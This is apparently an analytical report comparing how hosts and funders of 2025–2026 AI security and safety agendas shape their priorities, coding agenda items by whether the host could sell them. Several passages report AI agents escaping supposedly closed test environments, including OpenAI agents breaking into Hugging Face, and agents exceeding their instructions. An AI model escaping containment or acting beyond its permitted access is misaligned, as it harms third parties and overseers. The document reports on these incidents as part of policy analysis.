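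Some of this text would help a company like Irregular. The pages on red-teaming propose criteria for approving elite red-team organizations in advance, which would favor firms with established reputations. They also call for specifications to state how many person-years of expert work a test requires, so that labs can't underfund it. Both ideas have a security rationale, since a cheap test can give false comfort.

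Other passages go against the company's interest. Gekker and colleagues write that red-teaming by governments can give better results than commercial tests, because governments can draw on real intelligence. They also recommend that auditors rotate and that firms keep auditing separate from advice. That separation could be awkward for Irregular, whose co-founder Omer Nevo told Globes that it both tests the labs' models and helps train them to be safer.

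RAND's interests show up in the text too. The pages on public-private partnerships suggest that "neutral third-parties, such as RAND" could bring government and industry together to write standards, and several areas build on RAND's scale of security levels. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), Sella Nevo, the senior author from RAND, says RAND has a "key role in bringing those communities together." RAND may well be good at this, but the coding rule doesn't capture how a host benefits from being asked to host again.

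### What the authors disclosed

The unusually blunt disclosure lists Irregular's part in designing the method, says that two authors founded the company and hold shares in it, and states that "Irregular may benefit financially from the adoption of this paper's recommendations." It also covers Everett Smith, who worked on the agenda while at RAND and co-founded Watertight AI, a startup that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. Another author works at Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, but the disclosure doesn't discuss that firm's interests.

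RAND's peer reviewers, who had no financial stake in the recommendations, received the whole disclosure before they began. Their instructions were to check whether the interviews, workshop or scoring had features that could systematically favor the conflicted authors, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. Experiments can test whether telling reviewers about a conflict improves their judgment. These were good questions to ask, but the reviewers saw a finished study, so they could have objected to the conversion of scores but couldn't interview the 25 people who didn't take part in the first round. Gekker and colleagues don't report what the reviewers concluded.

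Gekker and colleagues acknowledge many of the limitations discussed above. Professional networks may have skewed the choice of participants, the groups were small, the conversion may amplify extreme ratings, and a search of public sources misses confidential work. They add that the counts of existing efforts had the least influence of the three factors. They don't list the hosts' role in writing the starting list as a limitation.

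People who learn about the agenda secondhand see less of this. Irregular's announcement, *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, describes the agenda as informed by more than 20 experts and doesn't mention the conflict of interest. The number is right if it includes the interviews, but at most 14 people rated importance.

It is too early to see whether money follows the agenda, which would be the sixth step.

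### Influence or expertise

One reading is that the vendor shaped the result. Irregular helped choose the subject, the guests and the wording, and its two core services ranked second and third of 68 projects on cost-effectiveness. The areas also reinforce each other commercially, because a security standard creates a need to prove compliance and an auditing protocol turns that need into paid work. The rule codes the standard as unsellable and leaves out this connection, which the disclosure shows.

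The other reading is that a company that tests AI models for a living knows what security they need. Events soon after publication give this some support. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July that their models had broken into real systems during its tests. The models had reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be closed. These incidents make the agenda's emphasis on AI systems as attackers look well judged, and Irregular had been studying such behavior since at least 2025.

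The same events also weaken the argument from expertise. According to Globes, Irregular accepted part of the blame for a wrongly configured internet connection. None of the 18 areas is devoted to the safety of the tests themselves, a risk that a testing company had every opportunity to notice but little commercial reason to advertise. Sharing information about incidents ranked second in importance, yet Irregular declined to tell The Record whether other clients had been affected, Martin (2026) reported in August in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Client confidentiality may explain the refusal, and it would also explain why such sharing needs an institution that vendors can't provide.

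The failure did not hurt business either. Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm* (2026) quotes Nevo as saying that relations with clients had grown stronger, and by late September Irregular was raising money at a valuation of $1.5 billion. A company in that position gains from wider concern about AI security almost regardless of which area ranks first. That makes it less likely that Irregular needed to tilt the ranking, though more likely that it gained simply from hosting.

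On balance, the ranking shows little sign of favoring Irregular's products. The company more plausibly influenced the choice of subject and the wording of the list, the parts of the process with the least published documentation.

### Data that would separate the two readings

The other 48 projects' scores would help most in judging whether the selection favored Irregular's services. If eight of the 68 projects matched those services, a random draw of 20 would include two or three of them, so two among those selected would be unsurprising. If only two matched, a random draw would include both about 8% of the time. Even that would be weak evidence of favoritism, because the two might just be good ideas.

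Breaking down the ratings by sector would help show whether the choice of participants affected the results. Four of the 12 people who rated auditing protocols gave them a 5. If all four came from industry, the average among non-industry raters was 10 or less, and counting only their votes would drop auditing from the cost-effectiveness list. If none did, that average could be as high as 82. The hosts have these ratings and could publish them without naming anyone, though they might have to combine the smaller groups because only three participants came from civil society.

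Dated drafts of the list would show who proposed auditing and red-teaming, and whether the researchers later merged or reworded any proposals. The scoring guide would show whether the conversion follows from its wording. The invitation lists would show whether invitees who didn't come differed from those who did.

None of this replaces running the workshop with a second host. The National Academies, which has no security service to sell, held a two-day expert meeting on AI security in April 2026 (D'Amico, 2026, *Securing AI Systems*), but a separate meeting with its own format can't isolate the effect of Irregular's involvement. A closer test would have an organization with no ties to either host invite its own 14 experts and run the workshop twice. One group would score the existing 68 projects to test the choice of experts, and the other would build a list from scratch to test the choice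 of list.

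## AI security meetings of 2025 and 2026 compared by host

This section compares meetings that different organizations held on related subjects at about the same time, which is the closest available substitute for running the same workshop under two hosts. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Zenity, a firm that sells security software for AI agents, hosted such meetings, as did universities and the National Academies, with public money or at a public agency's request. The resulting priorities differ, and some of the differences match what the hosts sell.

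### OpenAI's letter, summit and subsidies

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could attack computer systems, some of its agents got around the test's restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. TechInformed reports that about 700 agents took part and that Hugging Face recovered traces of roughly 17,600 actions. OpenAI published its full technical report on August 26. In an open letter the next day, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, it warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more common within months.

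Much of what followed involved Daybreak, a program that gives approved organizations access to OpenAI's models for security work. Its Blue tier covers defensive tasks such as reviewing code, and its Red tier covers riskier ones such as simulating attacks.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI launches Daybreak |
| July | Its agents break into Hugging Face |
| August | It releases its third cybersecurity model of the year |
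| August 27 | Open letter |
| September 3 | Summit for about 300 security leaders, and a $1 billion pledge of subsidized Daybreak access and support |
| The next week | Half-price Daybreak Blue for governments |
| September 24 | Fortune reports a coming model, GPT-6 Cyber, and a product to help customers use it |
| November 5 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber to a few approved customers |

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the company's reasons in *The Defender's Window*, an essay published before the letter. He wrote that OpenAI had underestimated its models' abilities and that the break-in gave a glimpse of what ordinary attackers would soon be able to do. He argued that defenders had a short time to find and fix their own flaws, because other companies were releasing models that anyone can download and that were only a few months behind the best. At least seven of his ten recommended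 steps hand security work to AI agents. He named OpenAI's products in two of them, but added that there were "plenty of competitors" and that the choice of tool mattered less than speed.

The danger was real. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) notes that on August 18 three US agencies warned of attackers using AI-generated scripts against industrial control equipment, including at water utilities. A public host might well have called a meeting on the same subject that month.

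More than 100 organizations signed at first, and the total passed 150 within a week. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, security vendors such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and banks and card companies such as Citigroup and Visa. Some had their own reasons for signing. Frank (2026), in *Why SpecterOps Signed OpenAI's Call for Collective Cyber Defense*, explained that his security firm had long held that sharing knowledge of attackers' methods leads to better defenses. However, because signing a finished text is different from ranking problems, the signatures don't show who would have written a different list.

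The summit took place at OpenAI's headquarters. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI is hosting 300 security leaders at its HQ on Thursday*, reported that the expected guests were corporate security leaders, including heads of security at Fortune 100 companies. The stated subject was how to get AI tools to defenders. That subject presupposes that defenders need AI tools, but a utility might instead need more staff or a way to disconnect old equipment from the internet.

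An OpenAI spokesperson also told Sabin before the summit that Brockman would announce wider access to the company's tools. The guests can't have shaped that decision during the event, so on this point the summit was closer to a product launch than to a priority-setting meeting. OpenAI had held two separate gatherings of utilities, and its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) says it meets with such groups "to learn from their work and help them use our tools." Both purposes may be sincere, since a company can learn about real threats and recruit customers at the same meeting.

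The pledge is the clearest example here of the sixth step, paying for what follows. It covers subsidized models, training and technical support, and OpenAI wants recipients to use it up within six months. Part of it goes to a pilot with MS-ISAC, a threat-sharing body for state and local governments run by the Center for Internet Security, which had signed the letter a week earlier. Many recipients have tiny security budgets, so the help could do a lot of good. But a water utility that builds its routines around Daybreak will have to pay, find another subsidy or switch when the credits run out.

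OpenAI cited the letter and Brockman's essay when it offered governments Daybreak Blue at half the commercial price. Daybreak Red stayed at full price. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) cites a forecast that worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity would nearly double in 2026, to $51.3 billion, and describes OpenAI's security models as part of a push for corporate sales.

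The timing doesn't show that OpenAI wrote the letter to sell GPT-6 Cyber. According to *OpenAI to unveil GPT-6 Cyber model* (Forlini, 2026), the company had already released cybersecurity models in April, June and August, so another in the autumn was likely with or without a letter. The letter probably increased the number of potential buyers who thought the matter urgent.

### Coding the letter's requests

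The letter contains 24 requests, six for each of four groups: all organizations, security companies, governments and the leading AI companies. By the three-way rule, seven of the requests are for things OpenAI could sell. All seven call for wider use of AI models in defense or wider access to those models. For example, the signatories asked governments to speed up "trusted access programs," and Daybreak is one such program.

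The other 17 count as not sellable. They include sharing threat intelligence, coordinating responses to incidents and raising standards for AI-generated code. Six of the 17 don't specify what form the defense would take. "Fix the highest-risk weaknesses" could mean a week of work by a utility's own engineer or a Daybreak subscription. If we count as sellable the three of these six that are closest to OpenAI's products (fixing weaknesses, building security tools and authorized testing), the sellable total rises from seven to ten.

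Several of the letter's requests for things that can't be sold are good, and a pure sales document would have left them out. The signatories want organizations to limit permissions and replace insecure systems, which can reduce the need for AI tools. But they don't ask AI companies to contain their own agents better, delay a risky release or compensate the people they harm. Their closest request is that agents' identities be "traceable and accountable." This omission is strange because the letter followed a break-in by agents belonging to its publisher, OpenAI, although the company did address its own failures in its technical report and in Brockman's essay.

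The signatories also committed to very little. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) found no deadlines or specific investments in the letter. OpenAI's own pledge a week later partly addresses this criticism.

### Critics who also sell security

*Security Leaders Discuss OpenAI's Call for Collaboration on Cyber Defense* (Alger, 2026) collects comments from seven executives at six companies. Chris Hughes of Noma Security said that many of the letter's signatories had an incentive to make security a business priority because that increases spending on what they sell. John Gallagher of Viakoo compared the situation to "an arsonist selling fire extinguishers." He suspected that the letter was partly self-serving publicity and partly an attempt to shift liability from AI developers to the organizations attackers will hit.

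Gallagher's practical objection may matter more. Industrial sites fix flaws slowly because they have to schedule downtime and a device might not come back on. If a water plant can safely fix five flaws a month and already knows of 60, it has a year of work ahead. If an AI tool finds 60 more, the plant has two years of work, and it is safer only if the tool also speeds up repairs or helps engineers choose which flaws to fix first. GPT-6 Cyber is good at finding flaws. Shao reports that researchers used it to build working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI seems aware of the problem, since it made faster repair a goal in its September announcement.

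The critics have commercial interests too. Gallagher of Viakoo, which sells security for connected devices, called automated repair across such devices "the only viable countermeasure." Three of the seven executives stressed that security did not have to slow AI or innovation, and none recommended doing without AI agents. We would expect this if competition among vendors balances one product against another but leaves out defenses that nobody sells.

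Yet two of the seven asked for defenses that can't be sold. Hughes thought businesses wouldn't change without market and regulatory incentives. Dana Simberkoff of AvePoint wanted tests like OpenAI's to be independently reviewed beforehand, and liability rules that don't leave the risk with the affected third party. A vendor has little to lose from such proposals when a different company would be liable, but the letter still didn't include them.

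### Summits run by vendors

Zenity began its AI Agent Security Summits in New York and San Francisco in 2025 and added London in 2026. Registration for the May 2026 summit was free. In its announcement of the October 2025 summit (Zenity, 2025), the company promised no product pitches or vendor showcases and said that more than 100 community submissions had shaped the program. These terms look a lot like the separation that medical accreditors require between a sponsor and a course, except that Zenity is the host and chooses the speakers. All 14 speakers in the 2025 announcement worked for companies. Later programs added speakers from Carnegie Mellon University and the nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance.

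A ban on sales pitches does not affect the host's choice of subjects. Zenity's *AI Agent Security Summit Returns to San Francisco* (2026) lists four themes for May 2026: real attacks on agents, prompt injection and related techniques, defenses that monitor an agent's behavior as it runs, and new research and case studies. Zenity sells such monitoring defenses. The invitation to the London summit, Zenity's *AI Agent Security Summit* (2026), describes security teams' challenge as making sure that companies monitor and govern the agents they roll out, not "to eliminate risk by stopping agent rollout." A speaker could still argue for keeping agents out of a system, but the host had already described that as the wrong goal.

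The London program was broader than this framing suggests. According to Zenity Labs' *It’s all about the Research at the AI Agent Security Summit*, it included a panel on policy and regulation and a talk on deceptive behavior in AI models by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for the leading AI companies. One keynote covered four cases from the summer in which agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, or in a British government test, went well beyond their instructions. A vendor summit therefore covered a problem that OpenAI's letter had left out. Zenity had no reason to avoid it, since stories about rogue agents help the company sell protection against them.

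Other conferences openly sell speaking slots. AI Security University's *Showcase your solution at the AI Pen-Testing Conference* offers vendors ten minutes on the main agenda to demonstrate, pitch, or explain a product for $2,000, rising to $2,500 after October 5. More than 1,200 people registered for the organization's previous conference, so with the same number of registrants, a $2,000 slot would cost less than $2 per registrant.

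These paid slots probably mislead fewer people than less visible sponsorship would, because a sales pitch is easy to recognize. By contrast, Coca-Cola's sponsorship of a session at the 2014 exercise congress came to light only through a records request. The subtler effect is on which views are left out. A company with a permissions product can justify paying $2,000 for ten minutes, while an academic who thinks some agents should not exist has nothing to sell and would have to get onto the program another way.

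### Meetings with public money or at public request

In February 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, backed a one-day workshop on AI safety at the University of Pennsylvania. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) names 82 people, two of whom worked for companies. It argues that safety is a low priority for industry because it is hard to make money from, so government should fund academic research on it. This argument is close to Anderson's point about free protections and is probably right about much of the work.

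Academics who depend on government grants would also gain from saying this. The workshop was meant to bring together researchers already funded by an NSF safety program, along with a wider group. Most of those grantees came from control theory, robotics-like systems and formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system behaves as required. Such methods feature heavily in the resulting agenda. The choice of guests may therefore have tilted the agenda toward proofs, as another host's choice might tilt it toward filters.

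The workshop's working group on attacks considered prompt injection well studied and thought that data poisoning, in which an attacker plants a hidden weakness in a model's training data, needed more attention for robots and agents. A company that sells prompt injection filters would have less reason to call the problem well studied.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-day exercise held in March 2026 at the Universitat Politècnica de València. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, paid for it with European Union funds. Thirty experts from universities, industry and government split into three groups. They listed likely uses of agents and the problems these might cause on the first day, discussed what made the problems hard to solve on the second, and proposed research and policy on the third. Each day people wrote down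 ideas alone before discussing them, which gives quieter participants a better chance of being heard.

The result has four themes: responsibility, consent, whom an agent serves, and recovery from failure. In one example, an agent trying to book a table gives the first restaurant its user's address, the booking fails, and the agent tries another. The user agreed to a reservation but not to leaving an address with a restaurant that couldn't take the booking. In another example, a medical agent needs detailed records so that investigators can trace a fatal mistake, but those records would expose patients' secrets.

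The host influenced these topics as well. The lead researcher opened with an overview of recent developments in AI agents, using one popular personal agent as an example, and experts in human-computer interaction, security and privacy ran the groups. The facilitators summarized each session and used the summary to set up the next day's discussion. We might expect such a team to emphasize consent and users. None of this involves a product, but another university with a team of cryptographers might have produced a list about encryption.

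The National Academies meeting in April 2026 is harder to classify because it had a public host but many speakers from industry. NSF requested it to identify research priorities for securing AI. According to the program, 12 of the 31 speakers and moderators came from companies such as Microsoft, NVIDIA, Qualcomm and Meta. Two more had both university and company roles, including a professor who leads a threat-prevention group at Broadcom.

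The program ended with 50 minutes on research priorities, beginning with takeaways from the session moderators. Both moderators of the AI agents session worked for chip companies. That may have made no difference, but anyone looking for industry influence at this meeting should look at the moderators before the sponsor.

The hosts also draw on the same pool of experts. Ken Huang, who spoke on the Academies' panel about agents, had been on the program at Zenity's San Francisco summit six months earlier. If the same people attend both kinds of meeting, the meetings should differ less, and any remaining difference is more likely to come from the questions asked than from the guests.

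### The agendas side by side

The table codes each list by the same rule. The items are the letter's 24 requests, the 14 subsections under València's themes, the nine research questions in the NSF workshop's summary, the subjects of the Academies' five topic sessions, and Zenity's four themes from May 2026.

| List and host | People from industry | Sellable by the host | Sellable by others | Not sellable | Examples |
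|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, OpenAI | Nearly all signatories are companies | 7 | 0 | 17 | Wider access to cyber models; sharing threat intelligence; imposing costs on attackers |
| AI security agenda, Irregular and RAND | 7 of 14 at the workshop | 2 | 3 | 13 | Auditing protocols; confidential computing; national deterrence strategy |
| San Francisco summit, Zenity | 8 of 9 announced speakers | 1 | 0 | 3 | Monitoring agents as they run; real attack scenarios |
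| Research priorities meeting, National Academies | 12 of 31 speakers and moderators | 0 | 1 | 4 | Red-teaming and evaluation; defining AI security; threat modeling |
| Safe AI workshop, University of Pennsylvania with NSF | 2 of 82 people named | 0 | 2 | 7 | Monitoring systems against formal requirements; certification; defining safety |
| Agent security exercise, València | 1 of 25 authors | 0 | 1 | 13 | Continuous auditing; liability; consent |

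Sellable defenses make up 13 of the 46 items (28%) on the lists with a company among the hosts, and 4 of the 28 (14%) on the other lists. A theory of commercial steering predicts a gap in this direction, but the gap would disappear if another coder moved four items on the other lists from "not sellable" to "sellable," which would raise the share there to 29%. Many of those items could be coded either way. València's researchers, for instance, mention monitoring tools and "smart firewalls" as ways to stop one agent's failure from spreading, but also redesigns that nobody could charge for, so that item counts as not sellable.

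The three public hosts sell no defenses, so a fair comparison codes their lists against each company's own products:

| Company | Items it could sell on its own list | Items it could sell on the three public lists |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7 of 24 (29%) | 1 of 28 (4%) |
| Irregular | 2 of 18 (11%) | 3 of 28 (11%) |
| Zenity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 28 (7%) |

Irregular's products did no better on the agenda it helped design than on lists made without it, which fits the conclusion that its ranking shows little sign of favoring what it sells. Zenity's four themes are too few to support a conclusion, because one fewer match would reduce its share from 25% to zero.

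OpenAI's letter differs greatly from the public lists, mostly because its subject is different. The letter is about using AI to defend hospitals, water plants and banks, while the public lists are about making AI systems themselves safe and secure. AI models are a more obvious remedy for the first problem than for the second. The Hugging Face break-in raised both problems, and OpenAI chose to convene people on the one for which it sells a remedy. It might have done so because attacks on water systems were the more urgent danger. If a government had convened the same 300 people on the same subject, some of the seven requests would surely have appeared on its list too.

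The lists also had different purposes. The Pennsylvania and València meetings were meant to produce research questions, which are hard to sell because the answers don't exist yet. The letter's signatories wanted organizations to act within months, and people in a hurry tend to ask for things they can buy. Trade summits exist partly to bring buyers and sellers together. Six lists, coded by one person, aren't enough to separate the effect of purpose from the effect of the host.

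### Items that appear on only some lists

A list's omissions are at least as informative as its share of products. Only the València meeting gives liability a full theme. Jenkins and colleagues want researchers to work out which company in a chain should monitor an agent, step in when it goes wrong or compensate a victim, and when those duties should pass to someone else. They note that revised European rules can treat software as a product whose maker is liable without fault. The letter comes closest to this when it asks governments to "impose costs on attackers," but it gives no detail. Anderson's group would probably agree with the request but want a budget for it.

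Both kinds of list include public spending. The Pennsylvania group wanted government money for university research. The letter's signatories wanted it for essential services that lack the staff or budget to defend themselves, and some of that money would presumably go to the signatories. Each group asked the government to pay for the remedy its own members provide, though both requests may be justified.

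OpenAI's letter omits the control of agents during testing, and the Irregular and RAND agenda gives it no area of its own, although OpenAI and Irregular both had tests from which models escaped. Jenkins and colleagues mention the risk of an agent escaping its bounds during a test, the Academies put agent containment on their program, and Zenity gave the summer's incidents a keynote. Hosts may be less inclined to put their own failures on the agenda than to promote their own products, and a coding rule that counts only products would miss this.

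None of the six lists has an item on when not to deploy an agent. Zenity's invitation sets the idea aside, presumably for commercial reasons, but the public lists omit it too. The closest item is a question from València about who should have the authority to suspend or revoke an agent's approval, which applies only to agents already approved. Most people who study agent security, whoever pays them, assume that agents will be deployed. A company host can reinforce that assumption, but removing the company would not be enough to get the question of when not to deploy onto the list.

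## Who hosts and pays for AI safety agendas

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, including unintended harm. A large part of it is alignment, which means making a system's behavior match what people want. Unlike most of security, the field has well-known researchers who advocate a defense that can't be sold, which is for companies to slow down or keep certain systems out of use.

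Agendas in AI safety often take the form of a call for proposals, in which a funder lists the problems it will pay people to study. The funder then makes most of the choices that a meeting's host would make. It picks the subject, writes the starting list, appoints the judges and pays for what follows. The sums vary enormously:

| Program | Amount |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder: technical AI safety, security and training of researchers | $351 million in 2025; on track for over $1 billion in 2026 |
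| OpenAI Foundation: "AI resilience" | Over $130 million, close to final in 2026 |
| Alignment Project, led by the UK government | Over £27 million (about $36 million) in its first round |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI companies and foundations | Over $10 million since October 2023 |
| UK Challenge Fund | £5 million (about $7 million), announced in 2025 |

The funders' totals cover different kinds of work, since the OpenAI Foundation's includes pandemics and young people. Even so, Coefficient Giving has committed far more than the others. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about 35 times the AI Safety Fund's initial funding.

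### The companies' joint fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that build the most capable AI models. They also paid for the AI Safety Fund, together with three foundations and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, administered the fund at first, and Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes it as independent. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, so the Forum has managed the fund directly since then, as Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* explains. There is no sign that the companies had pushed for this change.

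The second round of grants straddled that change. In late 2024 the fund called for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content (such as AI-made images and audio). More than 100 arrived. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the 11 winners of December 2025, who shared over $5 million. The Forum credits a rigorous review process but doesn't name the reviewers. Judging by their titles, the projects fall into these groups:

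| Type of project | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring or detection | 2 | Monitors that catch AI agents scheming |
| Red-teaming | 1 | Automated attacks that test for biological risks |
| Evaluations and benchmarks | 5 | Tests of whether agents can carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm |
| Other | 3 | How AI agents in a group sanction one another |

Eight of the 11 are sellable if we treat evaluation as a service that firms charge for, but only three are if a benchmark counts as a free document. The choice of subject explains much of this, because evaluation was one of the four topics. Synthetic content was another, but none of the titles mentions it, perhaps because the proposals were weak.

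The four companies mostly sell models, not tests of models, so few of these projects would lead to a product of their own. The companies do benefit from evidence that a model is safe to release, which was the most plausible reading of Strauss and colleagues' figures on company research. But a bad test result is a reason to withhold a model. The fund paid for benchmarks such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, addresses whether leading models could help malicious people do dangerous virology. An evaluation can therefore be a product and also provide evidence for a defense that nobody can sell, such as withholding a model. This makes it harder to judge whether a defense can be sold in AI safety than in email filtering.

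### Grants from single companies

A company that gives grants alone makes more of the decisions itself, and it often pays in its own products. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab, a startup that had recently released two models for anyone to download, offered up to $50,000 for safety research on such models, paid as credits for its Tinker platform. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests making models safer to open, understanding how alignment fails, and measuring and forecasting risk, and it invites other ideas. The first direction assumes that companies will release models, which is this company's strategy, though research on the third could find reasons not to.

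OpenAI funds outside research through several programs. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) reports that outside researchers will receive stipends, access to OpenAI's models and technical support from September 2026 to February 2027. Their subjects include privacy, misuse and the oversight of agents. For a $2 million program on AI and mental health, OpenAI's own experts read more than 1,000 entries, according to its *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025). In August 2026, OpenAI also gave grants to 14 projects on the economy and society. Its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) explains that these projects should test, challenge and build on proposals it had published in April. OpenAI deserves credit for paying people to challenge its ideas, but the research still starts from those ideas.

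The OpenAI Foundation is a philanthropy that controls OpenAI and shares its interests as a company. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the Foundation's resilience program. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he names the four areas the Foundation chose: biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and young people. For model safety, he wants independent institutions to evaluate models, public infrastructure to verify that companies deploy them safely, and more research on alignment.

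The OpenAI Foundation held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025, and gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A finding that cut OpenAI's value by 1% would cost the Foundation $1.7 billion, roughly 13 times the resilience grants. A funder with this conflict ought to support independent evaluation, but an evaluator who hopes for a second grant may hesitate to report such a finding.

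### The UK's Alignment Project and its company partners

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. The institute's *The Alignment Project* lists backers including the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, several philanthropies, and four companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The AI Security Institute set the topics. Its *Our priority research areas* starts from the challenges of stopping AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try, and designing systems that don't try. Staff turned these into questions for each discipline and referred applicants who wanted more ideas to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit. The background reading for a public fund therefore included two companies' agendas, though applicants could ignore them.

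Choosing the winners took three steps:

1. The institute received over 800 applications and shortlisted 101, so it turned down about seven in eight. One of its five criteria was relevance, which here meant fit with its own topics.
2. Shortlisted applicants worked with the institute's staff on their plans and budgets.
3. Expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60.

The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of the funded projects, none of which is obviously a product. LawZero, a nonprofit, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying the rules and incentives around deployed AI, including what a system should remember or forget. A Stanford group is testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

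The advisers who guide the fund's direction also have ties to AI companies and research groups. The AI Security Institute names seven, including the head of Redwood Research, whose list it recommended, and a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind whose role it had yet to confirm. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero. Nothing suggests that Bengio judged LawZero's application, but the institute didn't explain in its announcement how it handled applications from its advisers' organizations. Few people know this subject well, so any host would probably face the same problem.

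OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and enough for about 12 of the 60 projects at the average award of £450,000. OpenAI states in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence the selection and only increased the number of vetted projects that could go ahead. The timing supports this, because experts had already reviewed a large pool of proposals when OpenAI joined. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were partners from the start, so the timing doesn't rule out that they influenced the selection.

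OpenAI also thinks AI companies are uniquely placed to do research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders should explore conceptual and theoretical ideas. That division is reasonable given who owns the computers, but it would leave to the companies much of the research that comes closest to checking their own models.

Neither of the institute's two challenges covers whether to build or deploy a system at all, though the economists' project comes nearest. The fund did offer introductions to private investors in "commercial alignment solutions." At the launch, the UK government argued that solving alignment would remove a major barrier to AI adoption. The institute had planned to reopen applications in summer 2026 but now says a similar program is unlikely this year.

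### Governments that change the subject

In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work would not change.

The next month the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs the institute, opened the Challenge Fund. It asked for "clear, tangible security solutions" and tied the fund to the government's plan to speed up AI adoption (DSIT, 2025). According to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund*, grants went up to £200,000 and promoting adoption was one of the fund's aims. A request for tangible solutions favors filters over redesigns, much as a criterion of "usable within a year" would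 at the filter company's meeting, even though the department had no product to sell. However, the department gave priority to ideas that would not go ahead without its money, which should have worked against anything a company would pay to develop anyway.

The US change was blunter. In March 2025 Wired reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, home of the US AI Safety Institute, had sent the institute's research partners a new agreement. It no longer listed AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness among the skills expected of partners, and it asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias." It also dropped work on labeling AI-made content and tracing its origin. In June the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

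This case is unusually close to a comparison of the same meeting under two hosts. The agency and its partners stayed the same, the two agreements were fairly close in time, and the main difference was who ran the government. The change in wording is steering by almost any definition, and a wish to sell a product does not explain it. It is unknown whether the new wording changed anyone's research, since a laboratory can sign a new agreement and continue its old projects.

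Health researchers have begun to study this kind of influence. In *How governments influence public health research*, Senior, Teimouri and colleagues (2025) searched for literature on government influence because it can pull research away from academic practice and damage its integrity. Because they looked for accounts of influence, their search is better at showing what forms it takes than how often governments leave researchers alone. Fabbri and colleagues' review of companies has the same limitation.

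### An agenda that needed everyone's agreement

In April 2025, Singapore's government hosted a meeting of more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and leading Chinese universities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of the meeting and was published in May, with Bengio as first author. The organizers drafted it, partly from an international scientific report that Bengio had chaired, and participants commented on the draft. The agenda came with no funding, so there were no proposals to judge.

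The agenda has three parts: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening after deployment. It aims to identify problems that rivals could work on together because a solution would give none of them much of an advantage. It compares this to competing aircraft makers sharing safety information.

Although a government hosted the meeting, two of the three parts are sellable, since companies already sell risk assessment and monitoring. The organizers had some sympathy for slowing down. Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, all among the lead authors, had signed a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. But a text that both they and the leading AI companies could accept was unlikely to have a part on slowing down. Murphy and colleagues found that leaving out extreme views can change a group's result. Similarly,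 the need for agreement removes divisive items even when everyone takes part.

### Whether philanthropy narrowed the field

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It changed its name to reflect a growing number of other donors, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

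Coefficient Giving's staff choose the topics and judge the proposals. A call in early 2025 offered about $40 million for technical research in 21 areas, such as attacks on models and methods for seeing what happens inside them. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* shows that program officer Jake Mendel came from Apollo Research, which won the AI Safety Fund grant for scheming monitors. Judging technical work requires experience that few places provide. Coefficient Giving has also long paid for work on AI policy, which no company can easily sell.

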